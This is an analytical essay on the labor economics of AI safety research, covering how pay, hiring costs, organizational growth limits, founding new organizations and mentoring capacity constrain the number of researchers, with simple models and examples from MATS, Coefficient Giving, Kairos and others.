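*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that technical jobs typically pay better than fieldbuilding jobs, and gives this as one reason why most organizers of university AI safety groups want to become researchers. Running an organization often brings no more reward than doing technical research, despite the extra risk and responsibility. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that relative pay affects which jobs people in the field choose, even when they care about the cause.

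Nonprofits also have to keep up with pay at other employers, v. People presumably respond to w/v rather than to w alone, in which case headcount rises as (S/v) to the power e/(1+e). If safety budgets double while pay at AI companies rises by half, headcount rises by only 10 percent when e is 0.5 and 21 percent when e is 2. If outside pay stayed the same, the increases would be 26 and 59 percent. Part of a growing safety budget may therefore only keep people from leaving.

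Anthropic's stock market listing could raise or lower the supply of researchers willing to work at nonprofits. Employees still waiting to receive shares have a strong reason to stay, but those who already own a lot of shares may be able to afford to accept a nonprofit salary they would once have refused.

Even with a low elasticity, raises can be worth their cost to a funder that has more money than researchers to spend it on. Suppose the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count earn $250,000 on average, and every employer raises that by $100,000. If e is 0.5, the field gains about 110 researchers and the wage bill rises by $98 million, or roughly $900,000 per added researcher. If e is 2, the field gains 576 researchers at about $450,000 each. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 exceed $1.6 million for each of the original 600 researchers, or come to about $1.3 million each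 if their number has since grown by a quarter, so even $900,000 is within the range of what it now spends. The comparison is imperfect, because those commitments also pay for computing and for later years. But a funder can't dismiss higher salaries just because most of the money would go to people it already supports.

### Whether raises for current staff are wasted

In the table above, with e at 0.5, 59 percent of the new money went to existing researchers. That spending can still affect the size of the field, because the supply curve shows how many people will work in it at each wage, and some current staff would leave if pay fell behind. Suppose 60 of 600 researchers leave each year and 60 join. A $50,000 raise for everyone costs $30 million. If it halves departures, it keeps 30 people in the first year, at $1 million each. That is expensive, but those people are experienced, and the gains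 accumulate. With 60 recruits a year and only 5 percent of researchers leaving, the field would eventually settle at 1,200 researchers instead of 600.

Nobody knows whether pay has anything like that effect in AI safety. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in the field, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that the average for all fellowships is unlikely to be much higher. But these figures don't show how many people stay for ten years, and data on departures would be more useful for judging raises.

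Higher pay can also draw people away from other work. David and Hall analyze an economy with a fixed number of researchers, some of them publicly funded and the rest working for firms. The public budget sets how many researchers the public sector can afford, and the firms employ everyone else. As firms lose researchers, each remaining one becomes more valuable to them, so the wage rises. The percentage rise in the wage for each 1 percent added to the public budget is

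1 / (1 − (L_P/L_G)/ε),

where L_P and L_G are the numbers of private and public researchers, and ε, which is negative, is the percentage change in the private wage when private headcount rises by 1 percent. If one researcher in five is public and ε is −0.5, a 10 percent larger public budget raises wages by 1.1 percent. The public sector gains almost 9 percent more researchers, and the firms lose about 2 percent of theirs.

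If we treat safety research as the public sector and the rest of AI research as the firms, the result implies that safety could grow considerably without noticeably raising general AI pay, because it is much less than a fifth of AI research. That requires other AI researchers to be able and willing to do safety work, and METR's unfilled jobs suggest that many can't or won't at current salaries.

David and Hall also ask whether it is always bad for public money to pull researchers out of private firms. They think it might not be when firms are racing one another and duplicating work, though they found little evidence of how often that happens. The question matters more in AI, because people who believe that AI companies are making their systems more capable too quickly see two benefits when a capabilities researcher moves to safety. Safety work gains a researcher, and capabilities work slows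 down. The second benefit is probably smaller, because the company can hire a replacement from outside AI. In the model it can't, since the total number of researchers is fixed.

Coefficient Giving is already recruiting people from other kinds of work. It has approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Mathematicians who make that switch add to the field's research labor. Coefficient Giving also thinks that many people at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, but a founder who leaves a company's safety team may add no research labor, because they were already working on safety.

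Good pay today can also increase the number of researchers years from now, because students choose subjects partly by what they expect to earn. David and Hall point out that this effect can outlast the funding, since people who trained during a boom keep their skills after demand falls. But they also describe how scientists' pay overshot and became volatile after past surges in government research spending. A student who started a doctorate at the peak might therefore finish it during a slump.

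Students also have to know what the jobs pay. Romer had an assistant request application materials from the ten best US graduate departments in each of six scientific fields. None of the 60 sent information on the distribution of graduates' salaries, whereas seven of ten business schools included salary figures in the first packet. The number of computer science degrees showed no strong trend over the 1980s and 1990s, despite the arrival of the personal computer and the internet. Romer blamed universities as well as missing information. Far more students intended to major in science and engineering than did, and he suspected that departments preferred to keep standards high and classes small.

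AI safety has an advantage here because a fellowship takes months, while a doctorate takes years. Fellowships also have far more applicants than places, so paying fellows more would probably just attract more applicants. The case for raises is much stronger for experienced researchers, because they have well-paid alternatives and employers can't find enough of them. A single value of e for the whole field doesn't show this difference between fellows and experienced researchers.

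### Moving researchers between teams

One organization can usually hire more people by paying more, even when the field as a whole can't. Thomson and Jensen describe a market in which all firms hire from the same pool of workers and the government subsidizes some of the firms. The subsidized firms grow, the others shrink, and everyone's pay rises. Total employment rises only to the extent that the higher wage brings new people into the pool.

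Economists distinguish the supply of labor to a whole market from its supply to a single employer. Sokolova and Sorensen (2020), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, collected 1,320 estimates of supply to a single employer from 53 studies. These estimates measure an employer's power to set wages. When other jobs are poor substitutes, a firm can pay less without losing many workers. The estimates don't show how many people a general raise would bring into an occupation, because a worker who leaves a rival employer counts the same as one who is new to the occupation.

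Suppose e is 5 for a single safety nonprofit but only 0.5 for the field. At a wage of $200,000, one more researcher costs the nonprofit $240,000. If every nonprofit hires on the basis of that figure, they bid against one another, and one more researcher costs the field $600,000. Their common funder, Coefficient Giving, pays most of this. When one of its grantees hires from another by offering higher pay, Coefficient Giving may pay for both the new salary and the raises the other grantee gives to keep its remaining staff.

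A dominant funder thus has a financial reason to discourage its grantees from outbidding one another, and the same reason could lead it to hold pay too low. Discouraging these bids saves money without reducing the number of researchers in the field, provided that AI companies don't hire the people whose pay stays low. Limiting offers to people outside the field would also save money, but fewer of them would join. Funders would struggle to limit one kind of offer without the other, because a salary range that attracts an engineer from an AI company is also open to a researcher at another nonprofit.

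### People who accept less

Many people in AI safety could earn more elsewhere, and some would stay for less than they earn now. Suppose qualified people place a dollar value on doing safety work, spread evenly from zero to $400,000 a year. Each person joins if that value plus the safety salary is at least the salary offered elsewhere. If safety employers pay $300,000 and AI companies pay $500,000, the half who value the work at more than $200,000 will join. If companies raise their pay to $600,000, only a quarter will. Safety employers could win back the quarter they lost by raising their own pay to $400,000, but they would also pay $100,000 more to each person who would have joined anyway.

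A funder that could see how much each person cared would pay the most committed people least, which seems unfair and would give applicants a reason to hide their enthusiasm. Paying everyone a low salary is a cruder way to select for commitment, and it excludes people with children, debts or high living costs, however committed they are. But higher pay could attract people who come mainly for the salary, and they may be less likely to stay in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that the same may be true of fellowship participants who care less about the mission.

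Evidence from US government laboratories suggests that many people will take a pay cut, though a sense of mission may not always be the reason. In the late 1980s some federal agencies had special authority to offer higher salaries for hard-to-fill technical jobs. Federal auditors looked at the ten sites that used this authority most, five of them NASA research centers. The Scientist reported that about 35 percent of the people hired under it in 1987 and 1988 had taken a pay cut, in some cases of more than $20,000. An analyst who worked on the audit was surprised, and guessed that these people wanted job security and less strenuous work. A safety nonprofit that depends on a few large grants and is racing against the AI companies can offer very little of either.

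## How fast an organization can hire

Suppose a safety nonprofit raises its pay and finds 50 researchers who want to join. It still has to pick them out from the other applicants, teach them how it works and give each a manager. These adjustment costs come on top of wages, and they rise with the speed of hiring.

### What a hire costs

Hiring takes up staff time before anyone new starts work, because existing staff have to write the job description, read applications and hold interviews. Many safety organizations also set a work test or pay candidates for a trial, which someone has to design and grade. The new hire then draws a full salary while producing less than an established colleague. Other staff stop their own work to explain things, and decisions slow down because there are more people to consult. Some hires turn out badly, and the organization has to dismiss them and start again.

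Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser (2018), in *Hiring costs and labor market tightness*, put the average cost of filling a skilled job in Switzerland at about 16 weeks of wages. Finding the person accounted for 21 percent of that cost, low initial output and formal training for 53 percent, and the time colleagues spent instructing the newcomer for 26 percent. For a researcher on $250,000 a year, 16 weeks of pay is about $77,000.

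The cost was lower in Germany, at a little over eight weeks of wages, or €4,700. *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* (Muehlemann and Pfeifer, 2013) used a survey of 1,001 firms that had recently hired skilled workers. The firms reported how productive newcomers were at first compared with established colleagues, and how long they took to catch up. The paper valued the lost output at the newcomer's wage. Catching up took 3.75 months on average in both Germany and Switzerland, and about 3.25 months in California.

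A new safety researcher probably costs more to hire. The German firms mostly hired people who had completed an apprenticeship, at wages of around €2,400 a month. *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) found that Swiss hiring costs generally rose with the skill a job required. The averages also leave out bad hires. If three hires in ten fail, 16 weeks per hire becomes 23 weeks per successful hire, not counting the salaries of those who left.

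Even so, a well-funded employer can easily afford these sums. If one more researcher costs the field about $600,000 a year in pay, a one-time $77,000 adds little. It is harder to find enough of colleagues' time to train new hires. If instructors earn about as much as newcomers, the Swiss figures imply roughly four weeks of instruction per hire. A team of ten that doubles in a year would then spend 8 percent of its original members' time on teaching. That is manageable if everyone helps, but if only three of the ten know enough to teach, each of them would spend more than a quarter of the year doing so.

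### Penrose and Brooks

Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) builds a theory of growth around this shortage of experienced people. A firm can recruit managers from outside, but they don't yet know the firm or one another, and they learn to run it by working with the managers who are already there. The managers a firm has at the start of a year therefore limit how many more it can absorb that year. If it expands faster than that, it becomes less efficient. This limits how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can become, because this year's newcomers can help absorb next year's.

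*Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, a study of Japanese firms in US industries, uses the theory to predict that a firm that grows fast in one period will slow down in the next, because its experienced managers are busy dealing with the earlier growth. If that is correct, one year of very fast growth at a safety organization is weak evidence that it could grow that fast again.

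Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. According to Wikipedia's article on Brooks's law, he called this an "outrageous oversimplification" but thought it captured the general rule.

In Brooks's example, three people have four months for a job that should take 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, which leaves two people doing the planned work. At the end of that month, five trained people have seven person-months of work left, which will take another 1.4 months. They finish less than three weeks sooner than the original three would have, and they lose much of that gain in dividing the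 work five ways and testing the pieces together. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* reproduces the end of the passage, in which the manager keeps adding people. Brooks expected this to produce a worse product, and to take longer, than leaving the original three to finish on a revised schedule.

The argument depends on how close the deadline is and how large the organization is. A team that has six weeks to test a model before its release gains little from a recruit who needs four months to catch up, but an organization with two years of funding gains a lot. Three people form three pairs who may need to talk, 12 form 66, and 18 form 153. Organizations avoid most of those conversations by splitting into teams, but then they need people to lead them.

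### A smooth cost or a hard ceiling

Economists often assume that adjustment costs rise with the square of the number of hires. If an organization hires H people in a year, then

C = c × H²,

where C is the year's adjustment cost and c is a constant. Suppose c is $1,000. Hiring 100 people in one year costs $10 million. Hiring 50 a year for two years costs $2.5 million each year, or $5 million altogether, exactly half as much.

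The slower plan saves $5 million but has 50 fewer researchers during the first year, so the faster plan is worth its extra cost if a year of a researcher's work is worth at least $100,000 more than their salary. A funder that would pay $900,000 to add a researcher should choose the faster plan.

*Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs* (Hamermesh, 1988) traces the squared term to 1960 work by Holt and colleagues. They conceded they could hardly tell whether the cost per hire rises or falls with the number of hires, but chose the square because it led to simple rules for managers. Later economists mostly adopted it with no better justification.

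The European surveys suggest that costs rise more gently. Muehlemann and Pfeifer found that 10 percent more hires went with about 13 percent higher total hiring costs, so C rises roughly as H to the power 1.33. At that rate, hiring 100 people at once costs only 26 percent more than hiring 50 a year for two years. The margin of error on that figure runs from about 9 to 44 percent, well below the 100 percent it would be if costs rose with the square of hires. Blatter and colleagues also found rising costs in Switzerland, where an additional hire cost up to 24 weeks of wages, while average costs per hire were 10 to 17 weeks. Studies of French firms, however, found that the cost per hire stayed constant or fell.

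These measurements compare different firms at one time, and firms that hire many people may also differ in other ways. Few ordinary German employers try to triple their staff in a year, so the surveys can't show what happens to those that do.

Hamermesh thought part of the cost might not depend on the number of hires. An economics department, for example, spends about as much effort on interviewing and paperwork to hire one assistant professor as to hire three. Hamermesh obtained monthly figures for seven plants of a large US manufacturer from 1983 to 1987. The number of production workers hardly changed while output fluctuated a great deal, then jumped when output changed sharply. A fixed cost would explain this, because a small change in staff wouldn't be worth the trouble.

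If each hiring round in the earlier example also had a fixed cost of $200,000, the cost per hire would be lowest, at about $28,000, in rounds of about 14 people. Hiring one person at a time would cost $201,000 each. A fixed cost would therefore favor occasional large rounds, but the Swiss and German surveys found no sign of one. Factory employment is also a poor guide to research teams, which have more to teach their recruits.

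All these formulas let a rich enough funder buy any speed of growth, but a growth ceiling would not. If an organization can't grow by more than 50 percent a year without its work getting worse, it can go from 40 people to 60, then 90, then 135, and doubling the first year's budget won't shorten those three years. Penrose's argument suggests something like a ceiling, because a firm can't hire managers who already have experience working together there. Real organizations probably face a cost that rises gently at low growth rates and very steeply at high ones. The surveys describe the gentle part, but nobody has measured where the steep part begins for a safety organization.

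### How fast safety organizations have grown

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, grew from four grantmakers in early 2025 to ten in January 2026. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving reports in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that the funder's technical AI safety team tripled its headcount in a year and made roughly three times as many grants.

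*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests, based on these two cases, that foundations may be unable to grow any faster without losing quality. The review calls this a guess and notes that no foundation has said so. The guess is weak because the fastest growth anyone has tried is not necessarily the fastest possible. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs training programs and supports university groups, has since grown faster. It had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced a two-year, $50 million grant later that year, and it planned to reach 18 by the end of December.

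| Organization or team | Change in staff | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview, grantmakers | 4 to 10 | about a year | done |
| Longview, all staff | 24 to 35 or more | 2026 | planned |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety team | tripled | one year | done |
| Kairos | 3 to 12 | less than a year | done |
| Kairos | 12 to 18 | by the end of 2026 | planned |
| Epoch AI | capacity to roughly triple | not stated | planned |
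| Resolution | new, to reach 40 to 80 | two years | planned |

The figures for completed cases are actual counts, but the organizations supplied them without any test of quality. The cases are also very small. Longview added six grantmakers when it already had staff to run payroll and recruitment, and its plan for the whole organization implies growth of about 46 percent in a year. METR, which has 35 staff, would have to hire more than 50 people in a year to grow at the same rate as Longview's grantmaking team.

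Longview also showed signs of strain. In late 2025 its chief operating officer wrote that too many people were weighing in on some matters while too few knew about others, and that the organization had to revise new procedures repeatedly. This is the kind of coordination problem Brooks described. It did not cripple Longview, which directed more than $60 million that year, over twice its 2024 total.

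Redwood Research tried to grow fairly quickly, but by 2023 it had decided to shrink again. Its new two-year grant is meant for another expansion. Epoch AI plans to triple its capacity, which would require growth of 44 percent a year over the three years of its grant, or 200 percent if done in one year. Coefficient Giving funds both expansions, though it doesn't think every organization should grow.

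Safety teams at large AI companies may also be limited by headcount. Large employers commonly limit headcount separately from budgets, so a team can have a generous computing budget and no permission to hire. There is little public evidence about how strictly AI companies apply such limits to their safety teams, or how often the limits have delayed a hire.

### Who runs a larger organization

A research group of six can share its administrative work, but a group of 60 needs someone to run recruitment, finance and management systems. Safety organizations report trouble finding people for such jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially scarce. Leaving one of these posts empty can keep an organization from hiring several researchers. Candidates for them tend to be either committed but junior, or experienced but not especially concerned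 about AI risk.

Kairos argued in April 2026 that people who can run projects and organizations had become scarcer than researchers. Employers told its staff and their partners that research openings drew dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research openings often drew five or fewer qualified applicants, even when hundreds of people applied.

This is the opinion of employers and, in part, of people who run programs to train such staff. No one has published a count of unfilled operations jobs. Employers also disagree about whether commitment to the mission or professional skill matters more in an applicant. A shortage of people who have both may therefore be partly a result of how employers define a qualified applicant.

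A small set of interviews with safety organizations in 2026 found exceptions. One established research group had filled its operations post through a referral and no longer considered operations hiring one of its main problems. Another organization had hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety, who learned enough within weeks to be very useful. Marius Hobbhahn, who helped to found the safety organization Apollo Research, had worried about finding operations staff but then found plenty of good candidates. But while a new organization needs a capable generalist, one with 60 staff needs someone who has already run something that large, and safety is a young field with few such people. Finance and legal staff can come from almost anywhere, so employers who recruit only within the field for every operations job make their own shortage worse.

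### Starting new organizations

In 2023 Hobbhahn argued that existing organizations were growing too slowly to hire all the good people who applied, and that the field needed more organizations. He compared AI alignment, which then had perhaps 100 to 500 full-time workers, with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo program, which employed about 400,000. Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organizations could grow tenfold in about four years, or 78 percent a year. He preferred tenfold growth every two years, or 216 percent a year, which would probably require new organizations. The technical workforce grew by about 26 percent a year between 2022 and 2025.

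One reader replied that anyone able to found an organization could probably be a senior manager in an existing one and accomplish more there. Another pointed out that large companies usually grow at about the same percentage rate as small ones, and so add more people.

Penrose's theory helps to show when founding makes a difference. Suppose the adjustment cost depends on how many experienced managers, M, share the work of absorbing recruits:

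C = c × H² / M.

An organization with ten managers that hires 100 people has a cost of 1,000c. If it splits into two organizations with five managers each, and each hires 50 people, each has a cost of 500c and the total is unchanged. But if the second organization brings in ten managers of its own, so that both have ten, each has a cost of 250c and the total falls by half. The German survey gives some support to this form, since larger firms paid less to make a given number of hires, and costs rose with hires as a share of the workforce.

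By this reasoning, a new organization gets around the ceiling only if its managers would not otherwise have been managing. Hobbhahn believed there were many such people, some at large AI companies, where they had little reason to mentor newcomers, and others who had never led anything but could learn by leading three to ten people. Hobbhahn also thought a new team could spend its first year or so repeating or extending other people's research while it developed its own ideas.

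Coefficient Giving was more cautious in 2023. The person who then ran its technical grants wrote that seed funding often led to complications, particularly with young and inexperienced founders, and that the funder set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training. Coefficient Giving now has an open call for founders, Project Tailwind, for which it employs talent scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals and plans pitch days with other organizations. If experienced people are the main shortage, the call's success will depend on how well it reaches people outside the field's current leadership.

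Resolution drew much of its leadership from inside the field. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet was head of research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Researchers from both places are joining them. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers who could join founding teams are scarce, and that recruiting them may worsen the shortage. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, which will make its own growth easier but leave the training of junior researchers to others.

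Resolution's founders have other reasons for wanting a large organization. Researchers who share a building can combine ideas every week, while separate groups might exchange them every six months. A large organization can also spread the cost of the security it may need before AI companies will let it use their most advanced models. To avoid the usual drawbacks of size, Resolution will give a handful of research directors wide freedom over their own teams, including hiring. It would resemble several small organizations that share engineers and a funder, and how fast it can hire will depend on how many directors it can find.

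The grant allows for the possibility of slow hiring. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million, almost a third of the total, depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs.

It is less clear that founders in general are scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that they are, and no incubator that had reported a lack of promising founders. The paper's rough guess is that at most a few dozen safety organizations start each year and that perhaps only a few of them have much effect. Catalyze Impact, an incubator, introduced 11 new organizations from a single cohort. Producing founders may be easier than producing organizations that can grow to 50 people, because researchers who start organizations are not always good at managing them.

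New organizations also add few people at first. Ten with five staff each would employ 50 people, while a field of 1,100 growing by 26 percent adds 286. The new organizations would make their main contribution later, if they grew as Kairos did. If each reached 20 staff in its second year, together they would add another 150 people.

Hobbhahn thought that funding many new organizations was worthwhile even if more than half failed, because their staff would otherwise have had no safety job and could look for another if the organization closed. The argument was strong in 2023, when many capable people could not find paid work in the field. It still applies to many junior researchers, but it is weaker for the senior people best placed to lead a new organization, because METR and others are now struggling to hire them.

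## Senior researchers and the limits of mentoring

The senior researchers METR can't find, and whom new organizations need as founders, also train everyone else. They can choose a problem, notice when an experiment won't answer its question, and lead a project without much help. They can also teach juniors to do these things, and some of those juniors will eventually teach others. But teaching takes time away from research. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that 95 percent of surveyed MATS mentors said time spent on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects.

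### How a field produces senior researchers

Suppose a field has S senior researchers, and each supervises m juniors. This number m is the mentor ratio. Training takes t years, after which a share p of the juniors become senior. Each year a share d of the seniors leave. The field has mS juniors, and if one in t of them finishes each year, pmS/t people become senior while dS seniors leave. The senior group therefore grows at the rate

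growth per year = pm/t − d.

The values below are illustrative, because nobody has measured what share of juniors in AI safety become senior, how long that takes, or what share of seniors leave each year. If each senior supervises three juniors, half of them become senior after three years, and 10 percent of seniors leave each year, the senior group grows by 0.5 × 3/3 − 0.1, or 40 percent a year. If each senior supervises two juniors and training takes four years, with the other values unchanged, growth falls to 0.5 × 2/4 − 0.1, or 15 percent a year. After five years, a group of 100 seniors would grow to 538 in the first case and 201 in the second.

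Both rates are somewhat too high, because many juniors in a fast-growing field have only just started, so fewer than one in t finishes each year. If every junior needs exactly three years, steady growth is about 28 percent rather than 40 in the first case, and 11 percent rather than 15 in the second. A field that starts with only beginners and their supervisors produces no new seniors until the first group finishes.

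Money can change some of these values more easily than others. The table starts from the simple formula's 40 percent and changes one value at a time.

| Change | Growth per year | What a funder could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Four juniors per senior instead of three | 57% | Research managers, administrative help |
| 60 percent of juniors become senior instead of 50 | 50% | Better selection, better supervision, secure jobs after training |
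| Training takes 2.5 years instead of three | 50% | Little that is certain to work |
| 5 percent of seniors leave each year instead of 10 | 45% | Higher pay, longer grants |

The mentor ratio, which looks like the best value to change, affects the other values. If each senior takes on five juniors instead of three, and only 30 percent of them become senior because each gets less attention, growth stays at 40 percent. The field would train two more people per senior without gaining any more seniors than before.

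The table leaves out higher pay for juniors because there is no shortage of people who want to be trained. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS alumni would have taken part for $2,160 a month on average, less than half the $4,800 that fellows received that winter. The alumni already knew they had benefited from the program, so applicants might have asked for more. Still, cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour made room for about 18 more fellows.

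A funder can also recruit people who are already senior in another field. If ten experienced researchers a year join a field with 100 seniors, its growth that year rises by ten percentage points, the same as raising p from 0.5 to 0.6. They will need some time to learn the subject, but probably much less than three years. MATS has considered a residency of one to two years for them.

### What supervision costs now

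Suppose each junior takes up 15 percent of a senior's time. A senior with three juniors then produces 0.55 of a full workload. If each junior adds 0.1, the team produces 0.85, less than the senior would alone. If each adds 0.3, the team produces 1.45. The team breaks even when each junior adds 0.15, the same amount the senior loses by supervising them.

An employer may therefore lose output for months or years before a junior becomes useful. Hiring juniors can still be worthwhile. Three juniors who each add only 0.1 reduce the team's output by a total of 0.45 of a senior's year over three years. If half of them become senior, the 1.5 new seniors make up that loss in less than four months of full-time research. But this recovery starts only after three years of training, so someone who expects dangerous AI within three years should care mainly about whether juniors add 0.1 or 0.3 now.

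Fifteen percent of a 40-hour week is six hours, much more than the meeting time fellowships require. MATS told fellows on its *Winter 2026* page to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. Mentors also spend time reading drafts, answering messages and choosing projects, and a new employee probably needs more help than a fellow with a single project.

Rocket and colleagues calculated that mentors valued their time at $690 an hour and fellows valued theirs at $160, based on what participants said a support service was worth to them and how many hours it saved. At those rates, an hour of a mentor's time is worthwhile if it saves the fellow a little over four hours. A mentor can easily save that much by spotting a flawed experiment before the fellow runs it.

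### What employers say

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. It chose the organizations using its own knowledge of the field, and they included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report.

Teichman concluded that a shortage of people who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical organizations. Even with enough money, a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers. Employers therefore look for people who can set their own research direction and contribute immediately. They most trust their own experience working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they know. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because,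 as one interviewee put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. By contrast, some larger organizations had people available to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits.

The study synthesizes one interviewer's impressions. It doesn't report how many interviewees named supervision as their main problem, and it covers governance less thoroughly than technical work. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, because it provides the mentored experience that employers say they want. But employers know why they reject people, and their explanation is consistent with METR's unfilled jobs.

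An earlier MATS study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* by yams, Jones and colleagues, shows how the problem has changed. It drew on 31 anonymous interviews from the winter and spring of 2024, lasting between 30 minutes and two hours. Most organizations wanted "Iterators", people who can run many experiments and learn quickly from the results. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Those with fewer than ten were generally short of money and had little need for another manager.

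In late 2025 employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected to place more value within two years on people who create new lines of research, partly because AI systems would do more of the routine experimental work. These forecasts deserve some caution, since Teichman told a reader that MATS had not systematically checked how well the 2024 predictions had held up.

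### Why rejections and shortages occur together

Suppose an employer has plenty of money but only 45 percent of one senior's time available for supervision. It could hire three juniors who each add 0.3 and need 15 percent of the senior's time, for a total of 0.9. Or it could hire nine independent researchers who each add 0.5 and need only 5 percent, for a total of 4.5. The independent researchers cost far more, but that matters little to an employer that can't spend all of its budget. It will reject hundreds of capable juniors and leave jobs open while it looks for people who can work alone.

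Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, described the same calculation in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Once an organization reaches a certain size, he said, it has to ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and could soon do some managing too. Kidd believed that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 direct reports and that one on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. A manager can handle that many people only if most of them need little guidance, so these numbers don't mean that a senior researcher can train 18 beginners. This limit gives the manager another reason to reject candidates who need more guidance.

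Kidd also said that the Anthropic team was tripling every year. A team can grow that fast by hiring researchers trained elsewhere, but the whole field can't. At first, more money creates more openings for independent researchers, while the number of juniors the field can train stays about the same.

The number of applicants is rising much faster than the number of jobs. Kidd put annual growth at 40 to 70 percent for applications to MATS and about 25 percent for the field. If applications grow by 50 percent a year and jobs by 25 percent, there will be 73 percent more applicants per job after three years, even if employers don't raise their standards. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26 percent of applicants for summer 2026 had applied in an earlier round.

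### More fellows than supervised jobs

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship graduates in 2026, even though acceptance rates are often below 3 percent, according to its author's own research, which was unpublished at the time. Fellowships can grow much faster than employment because each fellow needs a supervisor for only a short time. If 2,250 fellows each spend three months in a program and every mentor takes three at a time, the programs need about 190 mentors at any moment. But suppose a third of those fellows, 750 people, take jobs each year and need three years of supervision. Once three such groups are in training, the field needs 750 seniors to supervise 2,250 juniors at the same ratio. In the 2025 count, there were only about 600 technical safety researchers across all levels of experience.

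Retention figures don't show how many fellows reach those jobs. Kidd explained that the 80 percent of earlier MATS alumni who work in the field include independent researchers living on grants. An analysis of several programs also found a rate of about 80 percent, but its compiler warned that the number might be unreliable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that short or remote programs may do worse.

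MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. It treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Neither the survey nor the 80 percent figure measures the share of alumni who now supervise others, which is p in the model.

### Are mentors really scarce?

MATS has many more volunteers to mentor than it can use. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and wanted a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had room for only 80 fellows. For the following summer, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, 115 people applied to mentor, and 57 mentors eventually took 98 fellows. One reader of the winter figures was astonished, having assumed that senior researchers were too busy to volunteer.

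Twelve advisors rated the winter mentor applicants, and MATS generally accepted those with an average of at least 7 out of 10, plus some rated between 5 and 7. It set these cutoffs partly to fit the 80 places, so the rejected applicants may well include good mentors. But some accepted mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and even after using its waiting list, MATS had only 77 fellows.

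MATS has grown by adding mentors. It had about three fellows per mentor in winter 2023–24, two a year later and 1.7 in summer 2025, and planned for 1.2 in summer 2026. Co-mentoring makes these ratios imprecise, but they suggest that researchers will readily take one or two fellows for a few months. Many get help with their own research in return. Supervising an employee for three years is a much larger commitment, and employers say they are short of people who can do that. But the surplus of willing mentors suggests that money could still expand short fellowships. In winter 2023–24, for example, mentors wanted more fellows than MATS could afford.

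### What a good supervisor is worth

Students of famous researchers tend to do well, but that proves little about supervision, because the best students seek out famous researchers. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, separated the effect of supervision from the effect of student selection by studying dismissals of professors that had nothing to do with their students. In 1933 the Nazi government began to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors from German universities. By the end of 1934, it had dismissed 18 percent of the country's mathematics professors. Some departments, such as Göttingen's, lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody.

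Waldinger used records of everyone who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938 and compared students in departments that lost professors with those in departments that did not. Most of the dismissed professors soon left the country, so they could hardly continue to supervise unofficially, and universities could not immediately fill most of the vacancies. The study could follow the students through their whole careers, some of which lasted into the 1980s.

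Waldinger measured a department's quality by its professors' average number of citations. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11 per student.

These effects are for whole departments, so they include help from other professors as well as the student's own supervisor. But Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the dismissals harmed the students of highly cited professors most. Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of the local department did not affect established professors' output, though good co-authors did. Experienced scientists could rely on colleagues elsewhere, but students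 had few contacts outside their university.

German mathematics was a mature field with professors and textbooks, while AI safety is young and its researchers publish much of their thinking online, so a newcomer to AI safety can learn more without a supervisor than a German mathematics student could. But judgment about which problems to work on is hard to learn from published papers, and a young field has fewer people with that judgment. The study is good evidence that supervision affects whether talented people become leading researchers, even if the size of the effect is different in AI safety.

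If better supervision raised p by Waldinger's 10 points, from 0.5 to 0.6, the senior group in the model would grow by 50 percent a year instead of 40. The same evidence is a reason not to appoint much weaker mentors just to train more people. However, Waldinger compared better departments with worse ones, whereas a rejected applicant may have no supervisor at all. A mediocre mentor could be a large improvement on that.

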